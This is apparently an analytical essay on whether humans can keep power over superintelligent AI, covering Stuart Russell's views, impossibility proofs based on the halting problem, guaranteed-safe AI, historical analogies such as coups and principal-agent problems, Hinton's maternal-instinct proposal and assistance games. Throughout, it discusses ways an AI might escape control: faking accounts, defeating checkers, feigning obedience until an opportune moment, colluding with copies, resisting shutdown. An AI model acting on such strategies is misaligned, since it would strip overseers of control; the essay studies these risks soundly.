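In the 2019 article, Russell judged the risks of AI "neither minimal nor insuperable". He was arguing mainly with people who saw nothing to worry about. By 2022 he wrote that the standard model made a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable", though he offered a new model as a way out. In December 2023 he told the Senate forum that AGI would bring catastrophic risks "given our current lack of understanding" of how to control it. All three judgments are conditional on engineers going on as they are.

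Russell's bluntest statement on the question came in his July 2024 talk for FAR.AI, where he asked, "How do we retain power over them forever?" and answered, "Obviously, we can't." He was reconstructing what Turing must have asked himself before predicting that machines would take control, so it isn't quite clear whether the answer is Turing's or Russell's own. Russell immediately added that asking the question in a different way might be a bit less pessimistic. Earlier in the talk he had called human control essential, which suggests he didn't think it impossible.

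Early in 2026 he was milder again. At a summit in New Delhi he quoted Turing's prediction and said that "we do not yet have an answer to his question", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In September NDTV paraphrased him as saying that people would find it difficult to keep power over systems more powerful than themselves. In November, when he was asked about the Riemann Hypothesis and loss of control, the task was described as "extraordinarily difficult".

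Russell's strongest wording is from 2024, and he softened it afterwards, so these remarks don't become steadily more pessimistic, although Time's profile *Stuart Russell* says that rapid advances in AI have made him more pessimistic. Most of the remarks are also spoken answers to journalists or audiences, and the choice between "difficult" and "extraordinarily difficult" may reflect only his mood that day.

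### Wang's remark

In the November interview with NDTV, Russell said that Wang had coined the phrase "losing control". Wang can't have coined it, because Russell himself wrote in 2022 that "we may lose control altogether". NDTV then reports that Wang had asked why anyone would expect humans to remain in control in the presence of superintelligence.

The source appears to be a long post that Wang published on X on 22 November 2026. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) gives its title as "Superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the relevant lines. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that keep improving themselves without limits, or over a superintelligence "1000x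 smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

These are extreme cases, so the remark leaves open whether people could control a machine that was only somewhat more capable than they are, or one whose self-improvement they had limited. "1000x smarter" depends on the single scale of intelligence that Russell rejects, although "in every field" makes the meaning clear enough. Wang also said he strongly believed in the possibility of a future in which all humans have greater agency, provided the whole industry left its "default path". The next day he added that other companies' leaders had already said much of this, and that his own point was that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

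So Wang agrees with Russell about where the present path leads. His agreement is notable because he runs one of the laboratories trying to build superintelligence, but he adds no new argument. Neither man can imagine how control would last, and since both are well informed and one has worked on the problem for over a decade, this is some evidence that it wouldn't. It falls short of proof, because engineers have often built things that earlier experts could not imagine.

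### Three ways of having no answer

Russell's words most often support the view that the question has no answer because nobody has found one yet. "Not yet" and "current lack of understanding" both suggest that more work might help. So does his question to Time about whether general-purpose AI or a way of making it safe would arrive first, which makes sense only if both are possible.

A question may also be badly put, as this one is if "more powerful" just means that the machines win every clash. Russell seems to think something similar. In 2024, almost as soon as he had asked the question, he replaced it with one about what task people could safely give a machine. In November 2026 he said that a positive answer seemed extraordinarily difficult "when you put the question that way". The two readings are compatible, since Russell may expect no good answer to the question as he words it and think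 that researchers have only partly answered the better question.

Or a positive answer may be provably impossible. Little that Russell has said suggests this, apart from "Obviously, we can't". When he told the Senate forum that the problem was insoluble, he was giving what he took to be Turing's view. His remark about an unattainable goal concerns machines that know exactly what people want, but a machine that didn't know many of a person's wishes could still stop when she told it to. His four premises don't amount to a proof even if they are all true, because a proof would have to cover every machine anyone could build, including one whose goals include people being able to overrule it.

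## What mathematical proofs of uncontrollability show

Some researchers claim to have proved that nobody could control a superintelligence. Most of these proofs start from a result Turing published in the 1930s about ordinary computer programs.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, but one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

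Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, it could be written as a program called the checker. Anyone could then write a contrary program, which takes the code of some program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. The contrary program runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the contrary program is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong in this case, so no checker can always be right.

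This rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still work out what many particular programs will do. Even a short program can be hard to predict. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, there is no such number. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody knows whether the search would ever end.

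### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied Turing's result to AI. They imagined a program called Harm, which takes any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. They proved that Harm can't exist, in four steps:

1. Choose any program T and any input for it.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T in isolation from the outside world and, if T stops, does something that harms people.
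3. T can't hurt anyone, because it is isolated. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So far the proof concerns programs in general. Its extension to superintelligence assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. The conclusion is that no algorithm can contain such a machine, where "contain" means stopping the machine from acting when its program would harm people and letting it act otherwise. Under this definition, keeping the machine permanently switched off would keep everyone safe from it but would not contain it.

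The Max Planck Society announced the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. That title is much stronger than the theorem. The journal version added that approximate methods might, at best, leave only an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which most people would be very happy with.

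### What the proof leaves open

The theorem covers all possible programs, but a designer chooses which ones to build. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They wrote that no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is safe.

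CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since engineers could design one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to work on. This is a good answer to the theorem but less reassuring in practice, because AI agents now write and run code, and CSER accepted that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees.

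The proof also doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. If "harms people" becomes "deletes the user's document", the same four steps show that no checker can tell, for every possible word processor, whether it will ever delete a document. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same is true of any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that nobody can prove that opening an app on a smartphone won't start a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They reasonably doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence that learns and adapts, but the theorem gives no further reason for that doubt.

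A gatekeeper can also reject whatever it can't verify. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which adds small programs to the core of an operating system only if its verifier can prove them safe. Such a gatekeeper doesn't have to solve the halting problem, but it will reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule on every possible machine of a few tiny sizes, admitting only those that contained no forbidden operation. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 72 percent to 47 percent as the machines grew from three internal states to five. A cleverer rule would admit more, though people might still be tempted to relax it if it rejected most of the useful programs.

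Real computers are finite, so a checker could in principle run a program until its time limit and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about that long. Programs this hard to check seem to arise rarely by chance. Of 2.2 million programs that he generated at random, about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every one whose behaviour he could establish. But someone who knows how a quick checker works can write a program to defeat it, and a superintelligence might do so. Passing many tests is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a superintelligence than for an ordinary program.

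Detecting harm is also different from holding power. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a control program could disable anything Harm flagged, but even a perfect Harm would be useless to people who couldn't switch the machine off. People can also sometimes hold power without prediction. If the farmer can close her valve when the water starts to rise, she doesn't need to know what the machine will do at the dam. She needs a prediction only if the flood would come too fast for her to react.

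### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI and that the best they can hope for is "Safer AI". One of the many definitions of the control problem he collects is how people could maintain "sufficient control, indefinitely" over more intelligent entities, which is very nearly Russell's question.

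Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who noticed that people use "impossible" to mean either that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy wants proofs where he can get them, but several important steps in his case rely on other kinds of argument.

For instance, he points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and he quotes a remark that researchers have so far found no method that would rule out bad outcomes. The remark is an informed opinion that supports only the view that nobody has an answer yet. The lack of a proof doesn't show much either, since people built aeroplanes without first proving that flight was possible.

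Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work in easier cases. But failure in the hardest case wouldn't show that easier cases are uncontrollable, and he agrees that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He predicts, but doesn't prove, that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case.

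He also says there is "no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. This is a judgment about how much risk to accept, and it seems wrong, because a low enough yearly risk could leave people in control for many centuries.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, breaks an interview with Yampolskiy into premises and labels each by type. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and the study labels this premise definitional. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but he cites no comparable law against control. He also says that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. But most bugs are harmless, so people would need to avoid only the disastrous ones.

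His best point in the interview may be that a self-modifying system could store part of its code elsewhere, so an inspector who read everything inside the machine would still not know what it was going to do. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on inspection, but only if the machine can write to places that the inspector doesn't watch.

### Impossibility results of 2025 and 2026

Newer papers claim further limits, including five barriers in *The Alignment Trap* (2025): people can't find a safe system, check that it is safe, learn it from data or store it, and training makes matters worse. One of the paper's theorems rests on special axioms, so it can convince only people who accept them. Another is that no alignment technique works on every system, which leaves room for one that works on a chosen design.

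*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) claims that some limits apply even to superintelligence, but its security limits are about preventing users from extracting protected information through prompts. A machine that gives away secrets might still stop when its owner tells it to. The paper also argues that AI systems, like people, will never be able to prove every truth in science, which is, if anything, a limit on the machines' power.

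Self-modification matters more, because a machine's safety certificate may not hold after the machine changes itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its next modification will turn it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. He infers that people can permanently certify a system as safe only once its behavior has stopped changing.

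Gumbau Mezquita infers more than his theorem proves. He assumes a way of modifying programs that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, but a designer could look for a way that never does. Suppose a translation program keeps adding languages, while a fixed component that it can't alter blocks every connection to the internet. Engineers might still be able to prove that the program will never go online, even though it does something new with each language. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can check a single fixed, finite system, though the check might take impossibly long. He also says his result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

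*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure can certify every genuine improvement a system might make to itself. The proof constructs a candidate that is good if the procedure rejects it and bad if the procedure accepts it. The paper describes this part as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. A cautious procedure would miss some improvements. People could tolerate that, but a company racing its competitors might not want to.

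### Guaranteed safe AI

No inspector could judge every machine correctly, so people who want guarantees will have to build machines that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw roughly this conclusion from Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They propose building AI systems from a limited set of operations that engineers have already proved aligned, and requiring every run to end.

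*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Russell co-authored, makes a more general proposal, with three components that together would give an AI system a safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. If a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier may instead put an upper limit on the probability of failure. For a warehouse robot, the model might describe how it moves and brakes, the specification might forbid it to hit anyone, and the proof would show that it always stops in time.

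The verifier can check the AI's output without understanding how the AI works. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a very capable machine could search for the proof and a simple program could check it. Because the checker needs no general intelligence, this partly answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and so would need its own supervisor.

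Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone will never give enough confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

A world model for a superintelligence might have to describe nearly everything, whereas a bridge builder's theory only has to describe things like steel and wind. The proof holds only as far as the model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the machine takes one step a second, the guaranteed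 probability of safety is about 92 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. The machine might still be safe after a year, but the proof would no longer be a reason to think so.

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is only partly convincing, because people might be unable to understand or check the AI's model even if it were accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could create a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

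Their solution is to have the model allow for a range of things a person might do, rather than predict exactly what they will do. The verifier must then prove the system safe for all of them. This suits the warehouse robot, which can stop no matter where a worker walks. Such a proof would be much harder for a machine that gives advice, because some people will react to almost any advice by doing something foolish.

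It is also hard to specify what the proof should rule out, because nobody yet has a formula for "harm" that covers everything people mean by it. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Alfonseca and colleagues avoided the difficulty of defining harm by treating it as a single explicit operation in a programming language, and Pérez-Acle points out that his own forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

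People who mainly want to keep power may not need to define harm. A rule against touching the farmer's valve is far easier to specify than a rule against harming her, and a verifier might be able to prove that a machine obeys the valve rule. But the machine could still persuade her to leave the valve open.

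## Cases in which a weaker party has ruled a stronger one

Russell's fourth premise is that a weaker party can't hold power indefinitely over a stronger one whose aims differ from its own. Some cases seem to contradict this. Children steer ponies, governments command armies that could overthrow them, and small elites have ruled millions of people for decades. Their relevance to Russell's question depends on what keeps the weaker party in charge and whether that would still work on a superintelligence.

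A horse is several times as heavy as its rider and could throw her if it tried. She stays in charge because she understands the horse far better than it understands her. Riding is therefore a case of intelligence ruling strength, which supports Russell's argument, because people would be in the horse's position with a more intelligent machine. More encouragingly, people bred horses for temperament over thousands of years, and engineers can also choose which machines to keep. But a clever machine, unlike a foal, might work out what it is being selected for and behave accordingly.

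In many other cases, the more capable side took over. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a survey of historical analogies for AI, cites the British colonisation of Australia, in which a society with better technology and organisation seized land from small, dispersed communities. Both sides were human, so the large difference in power didn't require a difference in natural intelligence.

### Agents who know more than their employers

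Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act in one's interest the principal-agent problem. The principal wants a job done, and the agent who does it has aims of his own. The principal can't fully observe what the agent does. ("Agent" here means someone who acts for another, which is narrower than the meaning AI researchers give the word.)

Suppose a shop's owner lives abroad and her manager could steal £1,000 a month. She audits the accounts in one month out of ten, and an audit always detects any theft that month. Stealing will lose him money on average only if the penalty is more than £10,000. If she can take only £5,000 from him, she must audit more than one month in five. She could also give him a share of the profits, so that stealing would reduce his own share.

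A shop's owner can control a manager who is better than she is at running it, but she needs auditors who can follow the accounts and a court that can make him pay. A superintelligence might produce false accounts that no human auditor could fault, and it isn't clear what a court could take from it.

States have a similar hold over companies, whose staff usually know more about their business than officials do. A state can cancel a licence, seize property or send directors to prison. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, describes how companies in pursuit of profit weaken this hold by acquiring political influence to soften regulation, becoming secretive, and undermining research that shows their products to be harmful. He expects powerful AI systems to develop the same abilities and use them faster and more effectively. Companies also have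 to act through employees, any of whom may refuse an order or call the police, a weakness that a machine doing all the work itself would not have.

### Governments and armies

Civilian rule of armies is probably the best precedent for Russell's question, because an army could remove the government it serves. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls this a paradox because a country needs an army strong enough to protect it, but such an army is also strong enough to take it over.

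In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treats civilians as the principal and the military as the agent. Soldiers "work" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences. A general who exaggerates the cost of an operation he dislikes is shirking, even if he works hard. Civilians can monitor the military through inspectors, reports and journalists, and punish it by cutting budgets, dismissing officers or putting them on trial. On Feaver's account, soldiers are more likely to obey when they share most of the civilians' goals, when civilians are likely to notice disobedience, and when punishment is likely to follow.

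Feaver also says that civilians have a right to be wrong, so soldiers should obey even when they know better. People would need the same obedience from a superintelligence, which would know better most of the time.

Monitoring and punishment explain everyday obedience better than they explain the absence of coups. A dismissed general goes home because other soldiers would enforce his dismissal, and a government with no loyal soldiers couldn't punish anybody. A government also can't punish a coup that succeeds. Suppose a plotter would gain *G* from success and lose *L* from failure, and his chance of success is *s*. Trying would leave him worse off on average only if (1 − *s*)*L* is greater than *sG*. With an even chance of success, the loss only has to exceed the gain, but with a 99 percent chance it has to be more than 99 times the gain. Threats therefore become less effective as the party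 they are meant to deter becomes more capable.

Coups are fairly well documented. Powell and Thyne presented a dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept updating it. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Powell-Thyne coup data*, a September 2015 version, lists 236 successful attempts and 238 unsuccessful ones. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives a later total of 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), and about half of them succeeded. That is roughly one attempt for every 25 country-years and one success for every 50.

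If every government faced a steady 2 percent risk of a successful coup each year, each would have a 13 percent chance of getting through a century without one. But the risk varies widely between countries. The 2015 data contain coup attempts in fewer than 100 countries, with 23 attempts in Bolivia alone. Many countries have therefore kept control of their armies for decades, and some for much longer, so a weaker party can rule a stronger one for a long time under the right conditions.

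*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, so they don't try without some assurance of success. The success rate therefore covers only attempts that looked promising to somebody, and doesn't show that an army would have an even chance at any given time. A machine that wanted power might also wait for a good opportunity, in which case years of obedience would be weak evidence that it would go on obeying.

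Progress has also been uneven. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* reports that coup attempts have fallen, particularly since the end of the Cold War. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* reports that Africa averaged about four coups a year between 1960 and 2000, and about two a year from then up to 2019. Coups then became more frequent again. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups on the continent between August 2020 and November 2025. In Mali, the colonel who led the 2020 coup led another nine months later.

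Armies that obey civilian governments usually have several reasons. Soldiers have relatives among the civilians, and many believe that civilians ought to rule. The army depends on civilians for pay, food and equipment. An officer who plans a coup can't be sure that other officers will join him. Engineers might be able to build something like the soldiers' belief in civilian rule into a machine. But a superintelligence would have no relatives to protect, and it would need people's supplies only until robots could produce them.

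### Setting the strong against one another

An officer's doubt about whether his colleagues would join a coup may protect governments more than anything else. After soldiers in Benin announced in December 2025 that they had ousted the president, his entourage said that the army was regaining control, Modern Ghana reported. The rest of the army protected the government from those soldiers.

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume remarked on how easily the few govern the many, although the many always have force on their side. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 guards and a million subjects, and a revolt will succeed if 20,000 people join it. All of his subjects may want him gone but stay home, because anyone who turns out with only a few hundred others will go to prison. The ruler bans meetings and censors newspapers so that people can't find out how many others agree with them. Such a regime can last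 for decades and then fall within weeks, once people see a large enough crowd.

Rulers also divide the stronger party into groups that watch each other. Many keep a separate guard to protect them from the army, although this can fail too. In Niger in 2023, the head of the presidential guard led the coup.

People could try something similar with AI systems by having some check the work of others. If each of three checkers misses 10 percent of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous plan in 1,000. If the three are copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10 percent, in which case two of them add nothing. Models from different companies would probably share some mistakes but not all, because they learn from much of the same text.

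Collusion is more serious than shared mistakes, because colluding checkers would notice the danger and keep quiet. Hume's subjects can't easily tell what their neighbours will do, but copies of one model could predict each other's choices quite well. Machines can also exchange messages faster than people can read them. In 2026 some AI agents acted together in ways nobody had authorised.

People might make collusion risky by rewarding the first machine to report a plot. They could also send machines fake invitations to join one, so that no machine could be sure an invitation was genuine. But a machine would report a real plot only if it expected people to give it the reward and preferred that reward to what it would gain from the plot. People would also have to be strong enough to act on the report.

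*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more optimistically that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly end up cooperating for mutual benefit, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. Machines may well treat each other this way, but this would protect people only if they were still one of the powerful parties. Machines could also make agreements with each other that harm people, as colonial powers harmed Africans by agreeing to divide up Africa.

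Checks among machines look most useful while people can still follow the evidence when two machines disagree. Once people can't, their power would depend on the machines' rivalry, which people could not sustain if the machines preferred to end it.

### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). If "stronger" means "more intelligent", he is nearly right, since most of the other cases involve parties of about the same intelligence.

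Hinton expects any clever machine to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton thinks trying to keep such machines submissive won't work, because they will find ways around it. He wants developers to give them something like maternal instincts instead. He argues that most caring machines wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. The usual worry is that a machine will resist being switched off because that would defeat its aims. For the same reason, it should resist losing its concern for people if that concern is one of its aims.

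The difficulty is creating the concern. Hinton told Zhao (2025), a journalist, that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. These instincts evolved over a vast number of generations because neglected babies were less likely to survive and have children. Engineers couldn't learn from many failures with a superintelligence. Hinton admitted at Ai4 that it wasn't clear to him how to create that concern technically.

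Even if most machines kept the instinct, that might not be enough either. If 1,000 machines each had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them kept it would be only 37 percent. The caring machines might restrain the others, but people would then depend on the outcome of a struggle they couldn't influence.

It is also doubtful that a baby controls its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she also takes it for injections that it would refuse if it could, so it gets its way only when she is willing to give in. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Hinton would rather people had an AI mother than an AI assistant because they could dismiss the assistant but not the mother. Anyone who wants people to keep power over machines should prefer the assistant for the same reason. Hinton's proposal is for people to be safe and to benefit from machines while the machines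 are in control.

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that she respectfully disagreed with Hinton's framing. She said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, and she wants AI that preserves it along with human agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* calls Hinton's theory strange.

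LeCun described the proposal as a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He would hard-wire machines so they could only pursue the objectives they are given, within guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans, along with simple rules such as "Don't run people over." LeCun's version keeps the submission that Hinton has given up on, so it comes closer to what Russell is asking for. Rules about collisions are fairly easy to write, but engineers would have to define submission precisely enough that a superintelligence couldn't find a way around it.

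When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he replied, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) has since tested a version of it in a tiny simulated world. A "mother" network trains a "child" network to judge whether an action is acceptable for the people it affects. The child earns rewards for a task of its own, but it must also help in time when the simulated people ask for water, which may be poisoned. The child can't choose an unacceptable action if an acceptable one is available.

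This veto kept working after the mother was gone, no matter how large the child's own rewards became. Balogh shows that reducing the value of harmful actions by some factor would not have been enough, because a large enough reward could outweigh the reduction. In tests that also covered speech, the protected networks did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

The experiment shows that a safeguard can survive further learning if the child can't alter it. Hinton claims that a machine able to remove its concern for people would choose to keep it, and Balogh has no general result on that. He also didn't measure whether the child was more capable than its mother, so the experiment doesn't show a weaker party controlling a stronger one.

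*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses the roles and treats AI as the child. People would align it at first, then gradually give it more autonomy and influence as it proved cooperative. They would also negotiate its goals with it. Good parents do something like this, but they end up with no control over their children. A machine that wanted autonomy would also have a reason to seem cooperative until it had enough of it.

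### A fern in charge of General Motors

Aguirre's comparison is much less hopeful. He likens a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would mean nothing. He also wonders how long the bylaws would last.

His argument is easier to assess in his other example, a chief executive whose entire staff work 100 times as fast as she does. If she approves their plans every Monday, they will do about two years of work between meetings. She could make them wait for her, but a competitor that didn't wait would have a large advantage.

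Aguirre uses Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory, to support the comparison. Roughly, a controller needs as many different responses as the system has ways of varying. In the law's simplest form, someone with 10 possible responses to 1,000 possible disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 100. But this holds only if any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. An off switch doesn't meet that condition, because it leaves the machine off whatever the machine was doing. So the law makes it very hard for people to direct everything a superintelligence does, but it doesn't rule out stopping one. Aguirre's claim that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact" seems too strong, though he accepts that some carefully constructed general intelligence might have provable safety properties.

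Aguirre also uses the fern to argue against the companies' plan to have each AI system align the next, more powerful one. In his example, a fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it. She writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same for an older one, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Aguirre thinks the company would then serve the fern only as far as its leaders happened to care about children and ferns. People could do better than the fern because they can test each system before trusting it to align the next, but the tests would become harder to judge as the systems became more capable.

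Unlike a fern, people can say what they want, but even perfect obedience might not be enough. In *Ant aligned humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want, as the ants' own concepts define it. In one of his stories, a disease spreads that the humans could have fought if they had spent some time learning about the world. People with power over a superintelligence might similarly fail to ask for what would help them most.

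The real cases differ in how much they offer people who want to control a superintelligence:

| Weaker and stronger party | What keeps the weaker in charge | How it fails | Does it carry over to superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant and parent | Evolved care | Neglect or abuse; the parent overrules the child | Only if engineers can create lasting care, and even then it gives safety rather than control |
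| Rider and horse | The rider's intelligence, breeding and training | The horse bolts or throws the rider | No, because people would be the less intelligent party; selecting for temperament might help |
| Owners and managers | Audits, courts and shared profits | Managers hide what they do | Only while people can check the work and enforce penalties |
| Civilian government and army | Soldiers' beliefs, dependence on supplies, fear of punishment and doubt about who would join a coup | Enough soldiers join a coup, or don't resist it | Partly, if machines accept human authority or can't coordinate |
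| Small elite and large population | The population can't coordinate | People discover how many others would join a revolt | Weakly, because machines may coordinate easily |
| State and company | Law, police and the company's reliance on human staff | The company gains influence over its regulators | Only while machines depend on people and property that a state can reach |

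## Russell's replacement question and the mathematics of deferring machines

In his 2024 talk, Russell replaced the question of how to keep power with a different one. He asked what mathematically defined problem a machine could solve so that people are guaranteed to be happy with the result, "no matter how well it solves it". In his own research, he isn't looking for a way to rule a superintelligence, and no precedent gives people a proven one.

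People in a contest with a machine do worse as it becomes more capable, but if the machine is solving the right problem, its ability helps them and they don't need to outmatch it. An answer to the new question would still guarantee less than an answer to the old one, because people could be certain of liking the result without having any power over the machine that produced it.

### King Midas and the standard model

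Russell thinks the standard model, in which people have to write down an objective in advance and the machine pursues it, invites the mistake of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up would do best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A far more capable machine told to prevent climate change might get rid of the people who cause it.

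People usually fix such mistakes when they notice them. Russell points out that in the old stories, the third wish is always to undo the first two. With a capable machine, people may not be able to undo the mistake, because the machine might act early to stop anyone from interfering with its existing objective.

Russell traces the problem of controlling machines to how AI researchers defined intelligence. People count as intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their own objectives, and researchers applied the same test to machines, which have no objectives until somebody supplies them. He would rather have machines pursue people's objectives, which the machines can't know for certain because they are in people's heads. The standard model, in which people give the machine a fixed objective, then becomes a special case for tasks such as chess, where people can state the whole objective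 correctly.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine cautious. Suppose that, by a machine's estimate, flooding a field is equally likely to be worth 8 or −4 to the owner. If the machine has no way to find out which, it will flood the field, just as it would if the value were certain to be 2, the average. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can learn more before it acts, for example by asking the owner.

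Russell accepts that this diagnosis doesn't quite fit large language models, which may absorb goals from the people they imitate instead of pursuing a goal that somebody wrote down. Making machines unsure what people want would solve the Midas problem, but developers would also have to stop training them in ways that give them goals of their own.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, described the mathematical model that researchers now call an assistance game. The game has two players, a human and a robot. Only the human knows her reward function, which scores each outcome by how much she wants it. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function she might have. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the reward that her function assigns.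 The robot can therefore do well only by giving her what she wants.

This doesn't mean the robot comes to share her tastes. If it sees that she wants coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, not start wanting coffee itself.

The robot learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose it thinks a farmer is equally likely to want a field dry for wheat or flooded for rice, and then sees her buy wheat seed. There is a 90 percent chance she would buy it if she wanted to grow wheat, and a 10 percent chance if she wanted to grow rice, since she might be buying it for a neighbour. The probability the robot assigns to wheat then rises from 50 to 90 percent. The robot also treats her commands, requests and inaction as evidence of what she wants.

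The human also has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, choosing paperclips, staples or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would infer only that she prefers paperclips, and might make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she values the two almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

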